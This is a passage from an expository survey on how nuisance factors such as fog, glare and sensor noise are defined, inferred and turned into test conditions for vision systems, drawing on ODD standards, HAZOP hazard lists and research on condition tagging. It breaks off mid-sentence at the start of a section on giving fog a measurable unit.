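# Nuisance factors in vision testing, and how conditions such as fog, glare and sensor noise become test images

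## Nuisance factors and the three spaces in which a test can be described

In computer vision, a *nuisance factor* is a condition of the scene, the camera or the image processing that changes an image but should not change the correct answer. Examples include fog, glare from a low sun, and camera sensor noise in the dark. Vision systems learn from example images, and their error rates can rise under conditions that people handle easily. Testers therefore want images that show particular conditions, each labeled with the correct answer. Such images are difficult to specify because people describe the conditions in words, while a test set consists of pixels and answers.

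Suppose a town runs a small driverless shuttle on a fixed route. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a pedestrian detector, a program that takes in one image and draws a box around each person it finds. The operator requires the detector to work in fog with 100 m visibility, with the sun low ahead, and at night. The shuttle is hypothetical, but vehicles of this type exist. ASAM, an association that writes standards for the car industry, explains how engineers describe operating conditions using the example of low-speed pods and shuttles that travel on predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists.

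Engineers call such a description the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the conditions under which a system is designed to function. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from SAE J3016, which defines driving automation terms. An ODD can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the idea came from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, and industry and government now broadly accept it. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Separate standards cover how to write an ODD down, including PAS 1883, which is listed in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

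An ODD describes the driving environment, not pixels. Fog with 100 m visibility is a state of the air, and "sun low ahead" relates the sun's position to the direction of travel. Abrecht and colleagues treat the ODD as a semantic description, which uses concepts people have words for, such as weather and road users. They distinguish it from the distribution of sensor data because the possible combinations of pixel values are practically infinite and nobody can specify them in detail.

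### Images, labels and factors

Three different sets are in play here, and it helps to give each a name.

*Image space* is the set of all pixel arrays the system can receive. A two-megapixel colour camera produces about six million numbers per image, so each photograph is one point in a space with about six million dimensions.

*Label space* is the set of answers the task allows. A classifier outputs a class name, the shuttle's detector outputs a list of boxes, and a segmentation system outputs a mask, which assigns a class to every pixel.

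*Factor space* is the set of all combinations of values of the nuisance factors. Its axes could be fog density, sun angle and camera gain (how strongly the camera amplifies its signal). A *test condition* is one combination of factor values for which a tester wants images.

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, use nearly the same three spaces: a space of images, a space of labels and a "semantic feature space" in which each point is a list of properties of the environment. Rendering, simulation or an ordinary camera turns each point into an image. The semantic feature space is broader than factor space as defined above because it also includes the positions of objects, which a detector has to predict.

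Factor space can be much smaller than image space. Each image in *MAPS* (2026), a dataset of computer-rendered objects, comes from a scene described by nine numbers: four for the camera's position and roll, three for the light's direction and power, and two for the background's hue and saturation. *MAPS* holds everything else fixed, including the object's materials and its place in the scene. A tester can reason about the nine numbers or choose their values, but the system under test receives only the pixels.

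### How an image comes about

One formula ties the spaces together:

$$x = g(c, s, u)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ is the task-relevant content (for the shuttle, who is standing where), and $s$ represents the nuisance factors. Everything left unspecified goes into $u$, such as the pattern of the brickwork, the colour of a coat and the random error in each pixel. The function $g$ represents the process that turns these into an image, which normally involves light, air, lens, sensor and the camera's software. The correct label $y$ depends only on the content, so $y = h(c)$.

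Achille and Soatto (2017) give the formula a theoretical basis in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance for a task as a random variable $n$ that affects the data but is statistically independent of the answer $y$, so $I(y; n) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. They prove that when $y$ is discrete, the image $x$ can always be written as $f(y, n)$, where $f$ is deterministic and $n$ is a nuisance.

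The theorem guarantees only that some $n$ exists. It gives no reason to think that $n$ can be separated into fog density and sun angle. The tester decides how to divide "the rest" into $s$ and $u$, and can revise that decision. If reflections on wet asphalt turn out to confuse the detector, for example, the tester can move them from $u$ to $s$. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information (2011)* uses an older, different division. It separates nuisances that have the mathematical structure of a group (roughly, changes that can be combined and undone, like shifts) from those that don't, and leaves a remainder of noise that has a complicated origin but a simple statistical description.

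The independence requirement is also too strict for testing. Fewer people are out at night, so darkness in the shuttle's recordings carries some information about whether a pedestrian is in view, and under a literal reading of Achille and Soatto's definition it would not count as a nuisance. A more useful reading is that $s$ is a nuisance if intervening to change it, while keeping $c$ fixed, leaves the correct answer the same. Darkness is then still a nuisance factor, and its link to empty streets is a property of the recordings.

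### A requirement as a bound

A *robustness criterion* is a statement of how well the system must perform over a stated region of factor space. Call the detector $f$, and let $m$ score its output against the correct label. Its performance under one test condition $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\big[\,m\big(f(g(c,s,u)),\, h(c)\big)\big],$$

the average score over many scenes and many values of the unspecified remainder, with $s$ held still. The criterion is

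$$P(s) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } A,$$

where $A$ is the region of factor space that the requirement covers and $\tau$ the lowest acceptable score. For the shuttle, $A$ would have to include fog down to 100 m visibility, and $\tau$ might be 95 pedestrians found out of every 100. The operator's one-line requirement contains no such number, so somebody has to supply it.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this into figures that a program can check. They used experiments with about 2,000 people to estimate how far a picture can be altered before people get worse at recognising cars in it. They measured the alteration on a scale from 0, no visible damage, to 1. For artificial frost the limit was 0.84, so a classifier's accuracy on frosted images up to that limit must be no lower than on the originals. Unlike the bound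 above, this criterion is relative, so a classifier that was already poor on clear pictures can pass. It also averages over the whole permitted range, so good results under light frost can offset bad ones under heavy frost, which the bound's "for every $s$" rules out.

Either way, checking the criterion requires images for chosen values of $s$. A tester cannot estimate $P$ at 100 m visibility from any number of photographs taken in clear air. Including the condition somewhere in the test set is not enough if the tester reports only one overall score. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that decide whether a wildlife camera image contains an animal. The model trained only on daytime images had an F1 score (a measure combining misses and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.711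 on real day images and 0.073 on real night images. The model trained on both day and night images scored 0.694 and 0.445. On a mixed test set of 964 images, 100 of them taken at night, the day-only model still scored higher, 0.705 to 0.694.

A test set for a robustness criterion thus need not resemble a random sample of the conditions the camera will operate in. Abrecht and colleagues likewise say that random sampling is not always suitable for measuring how one particular aspect affects a model.

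### What a nuisance factor is not

Whether something is a nuisance depends on the task. Rain is a nuisance to the shuttle's pedestrian detector, but it is what a camera that controls the wipers has to detect. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) defines a nuisance as anything that affects the data but is irrelevant to the task. Depending on the task, this can be the sensor's characteristics, the viewpoint, partial occlusion or the illumination. The same factor can be a nuisance in one task and the quantity to be estimated in another, even within one benchmark. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) includes an object's 3D pose among its five nuisance factors, and estimating that pose is one of the three tasks it tests.

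To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker starts from an image $x$ and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to its pixels that changes the system's answer, so that $f(x + \delta) \ne f(x)$. The attacker searches in image space, and the result usually does not correspond to any weather condition or camera fault. Jain and colleagues remark that such changes are mostly not realizable in the real world. Fog, by contrast, can visibly alter almost every pixel, yet it may be a step along a single axis in factor space. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes to the data.

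A tester can also search factor space for failures on purpose, so the distinction between deliberate and unintended changes does not quite settle the matter. Jain and colleagues adapted standard attack algorithms to change scene properties, chiefly the object's rotation, and one of these algorithms reduced a classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. Each failure they found is a scene that a person can describe, unlike a pattern of pixel changes.

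*Distribution shift* is the broadest of these notions, and people often use it loosely for all of them. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) define it precisely in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They describe each image by a list of attributes, of which one is the label and the others are nuisances. For a mammogram, the label could be "cancer" or "benign", and the hospital that took the picture would be a nuisance. A shift occurs when the frequencies of the attributes change between training and testing while the process that turns attributes into images stays the same. They study three kinds of shift, which *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) later adopts. In the shuttle's case, training images that showed pedestrians only by day and empty streets only by night would produce a *spurious correlation*. Having only a handful of foggy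 images among thousands would be *low-data drift*, and having none would be *unseen data shift*.

A shift is a relation between two sets of data, whereas a nuisance factor is a variable. Fog remains a nuisance factor even for a detector trained on many foggy images. A shift can also occur without any change in the nuisance factors. For example, if a school opens on the route, more pedestrians will appear in the images, but the weather and camera will be the same. The criterion $P(s) \ge \tau$ does not refer to training data, so testers can use it without access to that data.

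### Kinds of factor, and ways to get the images

Hashemi and colleagues use "semantic factor" to mean a condition that affects performance but is absent from the task labels. They sort these factors into groups. Imaging conditions concern the camera: colour or greyscale, sensor characteristics, and viewpoint. Scene conditions are weather, illumination and time of day. Content conditions include how cluttered the scene is, how many objects it holds, and whether it is urban or rural.

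The grouping is a useful checklist, but some factors don't fit neatly into one group. Night falls into different groups in the two datasets that Hashemi and colleagues use. The wildlife cameras switch to infrared at night and mostly record greyscale pictures, so night is an imaging condition there. The driving images stay in colour but get dark, with harsh bright lights, so night is a scene condition. Glare belongs to both groups, since the sun is part of the scene and the flare arises in the lens. The number of objects is the hardest factor to place. It can vary without changing the answer to a yes-or-no question about animals, but for the shuttle's detector five people instead of one means five boxes instead of one, so crowding belongs at least partly to $c$.

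A *mapping* is any procedure that produces images for a chosen test condition, which is a point in factor space. There are five kinds. In *selection*, someone searches existing photographs for those that show the condition. In *staging*, a crew creates the condition or waits for it, then photographs it. A *formula* computes new pixel values from an existing photograph, for instance by blending distant parts of a street towards grey to imitate fog. *Rendering* computes the whole image from a three-dimensional description of objects, light and camera. *Generation* uses a model trained on many images to edit a photograph or produce a new one.

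With selection and staging, $g$ is the real world and a real camera. The other three replace it with something else, so two properties need checking. *Label preservation* means that the original label is still correct after the image has been altered. If artificial fog completely hides a distant pedestrian, for example, it is no longer obvious that the old box should count. *Fidelity* is how closely images made this way match real ones under the same condition. A claim of fidelity needs to specify in what respect they match, because a picture can look convincingly foggy to a person and still affect the detector differently from real fog. Many benchmarks also give altered images a *severity level*, usually from 1 to 5, which ranks how strongly the alteration has changed the picture on the benchmark's own scale and does not directly give a visibility in metres. Fidelity now matters for regulation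 too. Under the United Nations regulation on automated driving that UN News (2026) describes, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

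## Why pixels and labels do not state the conditions

A folder of test images for the shuttle's detector contains pixel arrays and a list of boxes for each one, but it need not record conditions such as fog. A tester cannot count on working out the conditions afterwards, for four reasons. Labels omit nuisance factors by design. Different conditions can produce the same image. The camera records that could distinguish those conditions are often missing. The distance between two pixel arrays is a poor measure of how much their conditions differ. Each of these claims needs a qualification, partly because software can infer some conditions from an image fairly well.

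### Labels leave the conditions out on purpose

In the notation above, the label is $y = h(c)$, which does not include $s$. A long run of images without boxes may suggest that they were taken at night, but nobody could work out from a list of boxes that visibility was 100 m.

The task determines which conditions count as nuisances, so their omission starts when someone chooses the task, before anyone takes a picture. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) accordingly includes the task as a variable in its model of how labeled images arise.

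Some datasets label the conditions as well as the objects. *Seeing Through Fog*, for example, has a weather label for every frame. But *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) lists five driving datasets with object labels and finds weather tags in only two, BDD100K and Waymo's. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise say that images rarely come with metadata that match an ODD, because annotating a large dataset by hand takes too much time and money.

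Existing tags can also be too coarse. "Light fog" and "dense fog" are categories, but the shuttle's operator specified a distance in metres. This is less of a problem for images that a tester generates. *Nuisance-Label Supervision* (2021) notes that the procedure that generates such data can supply the values of the nuisance factors. The tester then only has to save them.

### Different conditions can give the same image

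The formula $x = g(c, s, u)$ maps conditions to an image. A tester who has only the image must infer the conditions from it, but $g$ is many-to-one, so different inputs can produce the same image.

Exposure is the simplest case. A pixel collects light for a short time, and the camera then amplifies the result. Before the pixel saturates, and before the camera's software adjusts the tones, its average value is

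$$\bar{x} = k \, L \, A \, t \, G,$$

where $L$ is the light coming from the scene, $A$ the area of the lens opening, $t$ the exposure time, $G$ the gain and $k$ a constant of the camera. Only the product matters. A quarter of the light with four times the gain gives the same mean brightness, so an image taken at dusk can be as bright on average as one taken in the afternoon. Automatic exposure exists to bring this about.

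An afternoon image and a dusk image brightened to match it would still differ in their noise. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects $n$ of them on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. If a pixel collects 1,600 photons on average in the afternoon, the standard deviation is 40, or 2.5%. If it collects 400 at dusk, the standard deviation is 20. Quadrupling the gain restores the mean to 1,600 but also raises the standard deviation to 80, or 5%. In principle, one could infer the higher gain from this extra noise.

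If the camera instead lengthens the exposure fourfold, the pixel again collects 1,600 photons with a standard deviation of 40. The dusk and afternoon images of a parked car are then statistically the same, apart from differences such as the colour of the light. Only movement could reveal the longer exposure. A pedestrian crossing the road at 1.5 m/s, 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, smears across 0.75 pixels in 1/100 of a second and 3 pixels in 1/25 of a second.

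Photographers call the trade-offs among lens opening, exposure time and ISO (the camera's gain setting) the exposure triangle. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) use it to explain why real image defects rarely occur alone. In poor light, a wide lens opening reduces the range of distances in focus, a long exposure blurs whatever moves, and a high ISO increases noise. All three defects can appear in one image, in proportions that depend on the settings, and changing a setting to fix one defect may only replace it with another.

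Blur is similarly ambiguous. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort image defects by cause and by visible effect. They point out that poor focus, movement during the exposure and smoothing by the camera's software can all look alike. One defect can also hide another, as when blur follows noise. They do not intend their taxonomy to recover an image's history from the final result.

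These kinds of blur look alike at a glance, but they differ across a scene. Focus blur varies with distance, motion blur depends on how things move relative to the camera, and software smoothing is often uniform across the frame. A whole street scene therefore contains more evidence than a small patch of it, but how much depends on what is in view. A picture with nothing moving in it can't show motion blur from passing traffic, however long the exposure.

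Fog raises the same problem for the shuttle's 100 m requirement. The contrast an object loses in uniform fog depends on the fog's density multiplied by the object's distance, so a person 50 m away loses as much contrast as a person 100 m away in fog half as dense. To estimate visibility in metres from a photograph, the tester must know how far away the objects are, which a single image shows only roughly.

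### The records that would settle it are often missing

Most cameras write such information into the image file. The standard format is EXIF, and *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) lists what it can hold: the camera's make and model, the processing software, shutter speed, aperture, ISO, whether the flash fired, the date and time, and the GPS position. If the camera is calibrated and $A$, $t$ and $G$ are recorded, the light is the only unknown left in the exposure equation, so the tester can solve for it. The time and position give the sun's height and bearing. If the tester also knows which way the camera was pointing, they can establish "sun low ahead", but not whether a cloud was in the way.

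Drenkow and colleagues (2024) write that public image benchmarks typically lack this metadata, for reasons including privacy, memory and how people collected the images. The benchmarks often lack challenging conditions too, they write. Their method estimates how much each camera setting contributes to a model's errors. This requires knowing the settings, so they generated synthetic datasets in which they knew every value.

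Some datasets do include these records. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a very large collection of web images whose download tool extracts the EXIF tags of every sample. The paper also shows the privacy risks that lead other datasets to remove the tags. About 102,000 of the images it examined had GPS tags, and 28.6% of a random subsample of 5,000 of those contained a precise latitude and longitude. About 5.9% of the precisely located images also had somebody's full name in the tags.

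Photographs that still have their EXIF tags often have an incomplete set. In *EXIF as Language*, Zheng, Shrivastava and Owens (2023) trained a model on 1.5 million photographs from the public collection YFCC100M. They discarded images with fewer than 10 tags and kept only the tags present in more than half of the images, which left 44 tags.

EXIF data also doesn't include fog density, and better record-keeping by dataset publishers would not change that, because EXIF describes the camera, time and place. Fog density has to be measured separately, for example with a visibility meter beside the road. An operator that films its own route can install a meter and keep every log, so missing records are mainly a problem for testers who rely on images that other people published.

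### Pixel distance does not follow the conditions

Research on adversarial attacks usually limits the attacker to a ball around the original image, meaning all images $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. For $p = \infty$ the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and for $p = 2$ it is the square root of the summed squared changes. A small ball does not contain all images of mild weather, so a guarantee for the ball does not necessarily cover light haze.

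A row of pixels across some park railings might have dark bars of value 40 and pale gaps of value 200, each four pixels wide. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, a quarter of the pixels change by 160, which is a root-mean-square change of 80. Light haze that moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards 200 raises the bars to 56 and leaves the gaps alone, for a root-mean-square change of about 11. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, yet it changes the pixel values about seven times as much as the haze does. In an image of blank sky, the haze could cause the larger change, because the effect of a shift depends on how many edges the scene contains.

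The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also explains that small shifts generally produce huge $L_2$ distances because pixel values change sharply at object boundaries. A model that withstands every change within a small distance of an image can therefore still fail when the image shifts by one pixel. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) checked this on the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. After scaling, rotation and translation, no picture remained within the usual bounds of its original, although people would consider the pairs very similar.

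Different conditions can also move an image the same pixel distance from the original. Becker and colleagues used PSNR to measure how much standard artificial alterations change everyday photographs. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel difference, and lower values mean a larger change. Fog at severity level 2 and added brightness at level 3 both measured 12.9 dB. Frost changed the photographs less at level 4 (10.3 dB) than at level 3 (9.7 dB).

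Even image distances designed to match human judgement can disagree with it. LPIPS, one of several such distances, compares images using the internal features of a neural network. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes a test in which viewers chose which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. A one-pixel shift left the viewers' choice unchanged but reversed the rankings given by LPIPS and another common metric, MS-SSIM. LPIPS doesn't separate conditions reliably either. In the measurements by Becker and colleagues, the lightest fog scored 0.206 and the lightest JPEG compression 0.215, although the two were 14 dB apart in PSNR.

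A tester can also define a distance that ignores shifts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes one that measures how unevenly the parts of an image move, so a uniform shift has size zero. This doesn't help with haze, which doesn't move anything. More generally, a distance is a single number, so it can't show which of the many axes of factor space an image has moved along. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) avoids the problem by searching directly over the angle of rotation and the size of the shift. With so few parameters, it is practical to try every combination on a grid, which it would not be for individual pixels.

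### Conditions still leave traces

None of this means that the conditions are absent from the pixels in the strong sense that no one could recover them. People recognise a foggy photograph at once. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s \mid x) \propto p(x \mid s)\, p(s),$$

so an image makes some conditions more probable and others less. If one condition explains the image far better than the rest, the answer is nearly certain. If several explain it about equally well, the answer depends mostly on $p(s)$, which expresses how common each condition was expected to be before anyone looked.

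Even camera settings leave traces in a network's image features. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the values of their 44 EXIF tags from these features, using simple linear classifiers. Average accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.12 for always choosing the most common value. Most predictions were still wrong, and the researchers call direct prediction of such properties error-prone.

Weather and place are easier for people to name, and vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can name them too. *ContextVLM* (2024) asked yes-or-no questions about driving contexts and reported over 98% accuracy even for tunnels and bridges, but both are rare in its dataset, so a program that always answered "no" would also have scored highly.

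In a harder test, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) asked in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* whether such models could recognise the elements of an ODD *zero-shot*, meaning without any training for the task. They listed 232 concepts, partly drawn from the standard ISO 34503, and collected 10 images for each. The list has 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", which are properties of the surroundings that can cause trouble, such as a sign that has become hard to read. They chose each image by hand to show its concept unambiguously, and most show daytime scenes.

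GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the wording of the request. When it received all 232 concepts as one flat list, it named the intended concept for 40% of the images, a recall of 0.40. Splitting the list among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised recall to 0.59. Adding written reasoning steps raised it to 0.73. For weather, the steps were to look for precipitation or poor visibility, identify the main phenomenon and then judge its intensity. Asking the model to recheck its own answers reduced recall to 0.36. Asking it to identify the type of road first, and then only the concepts that fit that type, reduced recall to 0.22, because early mistakes carried through to later answers.

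The researchers then ran the best prompt on four models:

| Model | Overall recall | Weather | Trigger conditions | Scenery | Markings | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

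The weather column is based on 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o is about six images. The scores are for whole groups, so they also don't show whether fog is easier to recognise than hail. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Recall also does not measure false reports, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to tag a dataset. A model that reports fog in every picture would have perfect recall for fog. The researchers did count false reports in a second test, on street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, but that test mainly covered fixed things such as signs and road markings. Gemini found 97.7% of the elements in that test, but 29% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving, but useful for offline work where people can catch the mistakes.

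Their daytime images also leave out the combination that matters most for the shuttle. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested weather tagging on 800 frames from *Seeing Through Fog*, 100 for each combination of weather (snow, dense fog, light fog or clear air) and time (day or night). Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, correctly labeled 56% of the light-fog frames taken by day and 9% of those taken at night. Random guessing among the four conditions would give 25%. Some errors may come from differences between the model's categories and the annotators'. A physical cause is also plausible, because fog shows by day by making distant things pale, but at night the distance is black anyway, except near lamps.

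For the shuttle, an image usually shows whether it is day or night, though a tunnel or a long exposure can mislead. In the wildlife pictures that Hashemi and colleagues used, the switch to greyscale is a strong hint of night. Dense fog by day is likely to be recognisable. A low sun is obvious when it is in the frame, and long shadows can reveal it when it isn't. Visibility in metres, light fog at night, the separate contributions of light, exposure time and gain, and the cause of a blur remain ambiguous in a single image unless the scene contains the right clues.

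### An inferred tag is an estimate

Testers use inferred tags. The weather images in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues have only the coarse label "weather", so *CNS-Bench* (2025) assigned each image to rain, snow, fog or "unknown" by its similarity to short texts. In a visual check, the assignments agreed with human perception, and doubtful images tended to end up in "unknown". Setting doubtful images aside is sensible, but it means that the images tagged "fog" lean towards obvious fog.

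Wrong tags distort the measured performance. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 30% of pedestrians in fog and 5% in clear air. Suppose also that a "fog" tag is right for 60% of the pedestrians in images that carry it, and a "clear" tag for 95%. The measured miss rate under "fog" is then $0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$, so the tester underestimates the problem by a third. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction. If $a$ and $b$ are the measured error rates under the two tags, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of those tags that are right, the true error rate in fog is

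$$\frac{a\,q - b\,(1-p)}{p + q - 1}.$$

Here $b = 0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0625$, and the formula returns 0.30. The researchers checked only 60 images per attribute by hand to estimate how often the tags were right.

They also tested the correction on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs that already had attribute labels. The system had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 0.69. Tags from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, gave an estimate of 0.38, which the correction raised to 0.61. For people with hats and without beards, the correction overshot, giving 0.69 against a true rate of 0.51.

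This formula assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. For example, if the tagger misses thin fog, in which the detector does better, the images tagged "fog" are harder than foggy images in general. CLIP did worse on pedestrians in street scenes than on portraits, and the researchers attribute this partly to low light and occlusion, which also make pedestrians hard to detect. A roadside visibility meter can also be wrong, but its errors don't depend on the photograph.

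## Turning a requirement into factors, values and test conditions

Condition tags help only after someone has decided which conditions to test. The shuttle's operator named fog, a low sun and night, but a detector can also fail in conditions the operator didn't mention, such as dust on the windscreen. A tester therefore has to find the other factors, give each factor measurable values, and choose which combinations of values to test.

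### Finding the factors

Chemical engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to imagine what could go wrong in a plant. They take one property of one part of the plant, such as the flow in a pipe, and combine it with each *guide word* on a short list, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For "reverse flow", they ask what could push liquid backwards through that pipe and what would happen then.

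*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. It follows information from the scene to the system's answer, and a hazard is anything that causes some of that information to be lost. The route has seven *locations*: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, several objects interacting, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has *parameters*. For the medium, these are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. *CV-HAZOP* also adds ten guide words for space and time, such as "in front of/behind" and "faster/slower", to the seven standard ones.

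The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. For each one, the contributors wrote down what it could mean, what would follow, and what hazard that would create. Some combinations produced several entries and others none, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took a year. At least three of the four authors covered each location, and they credit six other contributors.

For the low sun, the location is "light sources", the parameter is "position" and the guide word is "in front of". The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* interprets this combination as a light source in the scene, which the camera may see directly. Entries 45 to 48 list four hazards: overexposure of parts of the image, reflections from the optics, false rays, and blooming, in which saturated pixels spill into their neighbours. Combining "intensity" with "more" gives entry 125, in which strong light overexposes the objects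 it falls on.

The neighbouring guide word "behind" is arguably more useful, because it leads to a condition the operator did not ask about. With the sun behind the camera, shadows are short and hardly visible, smooth surfaces lose contrast, and the vehicle can cast its own shadow into the scene (entries 50 to 53). Fog appears under the medium, where "more" particles reduce transparency and shorten the range of visibility. None of these entries gives a number, so the tester has to decide how much more than expected "more" means.

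### Checking datasets against the list

Testers can also use the list to find what an existing dataset lacks. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and they could not decide the other 106 from the test data alone. They then searched three well-known datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard.

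| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards found involved overexposure, underexposure, too little texture or occlusion. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were absent from all three datasets.

To test whether the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms and compared the error rate inside the marked areas with the rate over whole images. The ratio ranged from 1.05 to 2.23. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. The annotators were vision experts who presumably knew where stereo matching struggles, so the experiment is better evidence that the hazards are real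 than that the list reveals unfamiliar ones. KITTI's results were erratic. Its correct depths came from a laser scanner, which, like stereo algorithms, has difficulty with reflective or very dark surfaces. The scanner covered 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% in the marked areas, so many of the hardest pixels were not scored.

By 2018 the list had grown to about 1,500 entries, according to *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018). That is too many to label by hand, so for WildDash, a dataset of driving scenes from around the world, the team merged the main hazards into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, windscreen problems, and "particles", which covers mist, fog, rain, snow and falling leaves. Annotators rated each group in each image as none, low or high, and the team aimed for more than 15 frames for each level of each group. *Test data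 for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes a larger successor, WildDash 2, for which classifiers look for likely hazards so that people have fewer frames to search. The ten groups are of little help to the shuttle's tester because they don't separate fog from falling leaves.

Many vehicles also carry a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, partly to compensate for the camera's weaknesses. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) looked for hazards that affect both sensors. The researchers added the lidar's laser emitter as a location, and five experts wrote 136 entries, each linked to an existing stereo hazard. The researchers then used classifiers to pick 3,455 frames with likely camera hazards from A2D2, Audi's driving dataset, and inspected the lidar data by hand. The lidar data was badly degraded in 181 of the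 639 frames with particles, many of which showed spray on wet motorways, but in only four of the 2,691 overexposed frames.

That last figure is weak evidence about a low sun, because much of the overexposure was bright sky without the sun in view, and a lidar gets no echo from the sky anyway. A laboratory test by the same team is closer to the shuttle's case. Infrared lamps shining on a test object had no noticeable effect on the lidar, but lamps facing the lidar caused gaps in its data around each lamp.

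HAZOP can also start from the system's mistakes. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) focus on errors in a vehicle's internal model of its surroundings, such as an undetected obstacle, and adapt the guide words to systems that learn from data.

### What the standards add

ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, with three main branches covering scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. It gives the operator and the tester a shared vocabulary that includes fog but not camera gain, which belongs to the vehicle rather than its surroundings. The taxonomy also doesn't identify which of its entries will impair a detector. ISO 34505:2025 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. A scenario here is a traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind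 a parked van, so the tester still has to work out what the camera would record.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, addresses datasets directly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers map each safety requirement and each aspect of the ODD to a dataset requirement, then check properties such as completeness and independence. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the vehicle must work at night. Putting successive frames of one video into both the training and test sets violates independence. The standard also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation, and the paper discusses four methods for this, including HAZOP.

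Their account leaves the quantities to the developer. One of their sample requirements is that the real-world test set contain at least 2,200 frames, but 2,200 frames of clear daylight would satisfy it. A more useful requirement would specify a number of images for each test condition.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) partly does this for a driverless regional train whose camera has to find the track. It derives six groups of conditions from the ODD and the system's specifications: sensor noise, adverse lighting, dust or droplets on the sensor, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometric changes. As in the shuttle's criterion, performance must reach a threshold under every condition, but here experts set a separate threshold for each condition according to how likely and how serious it is. These thresholds do not define "bad weather", however, so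 two teams could meet the same threshold with very different images.

### Giving each factor values

Fog has a good unit. In uniform fog, an object's contrast against its background falls with distance $d$ as

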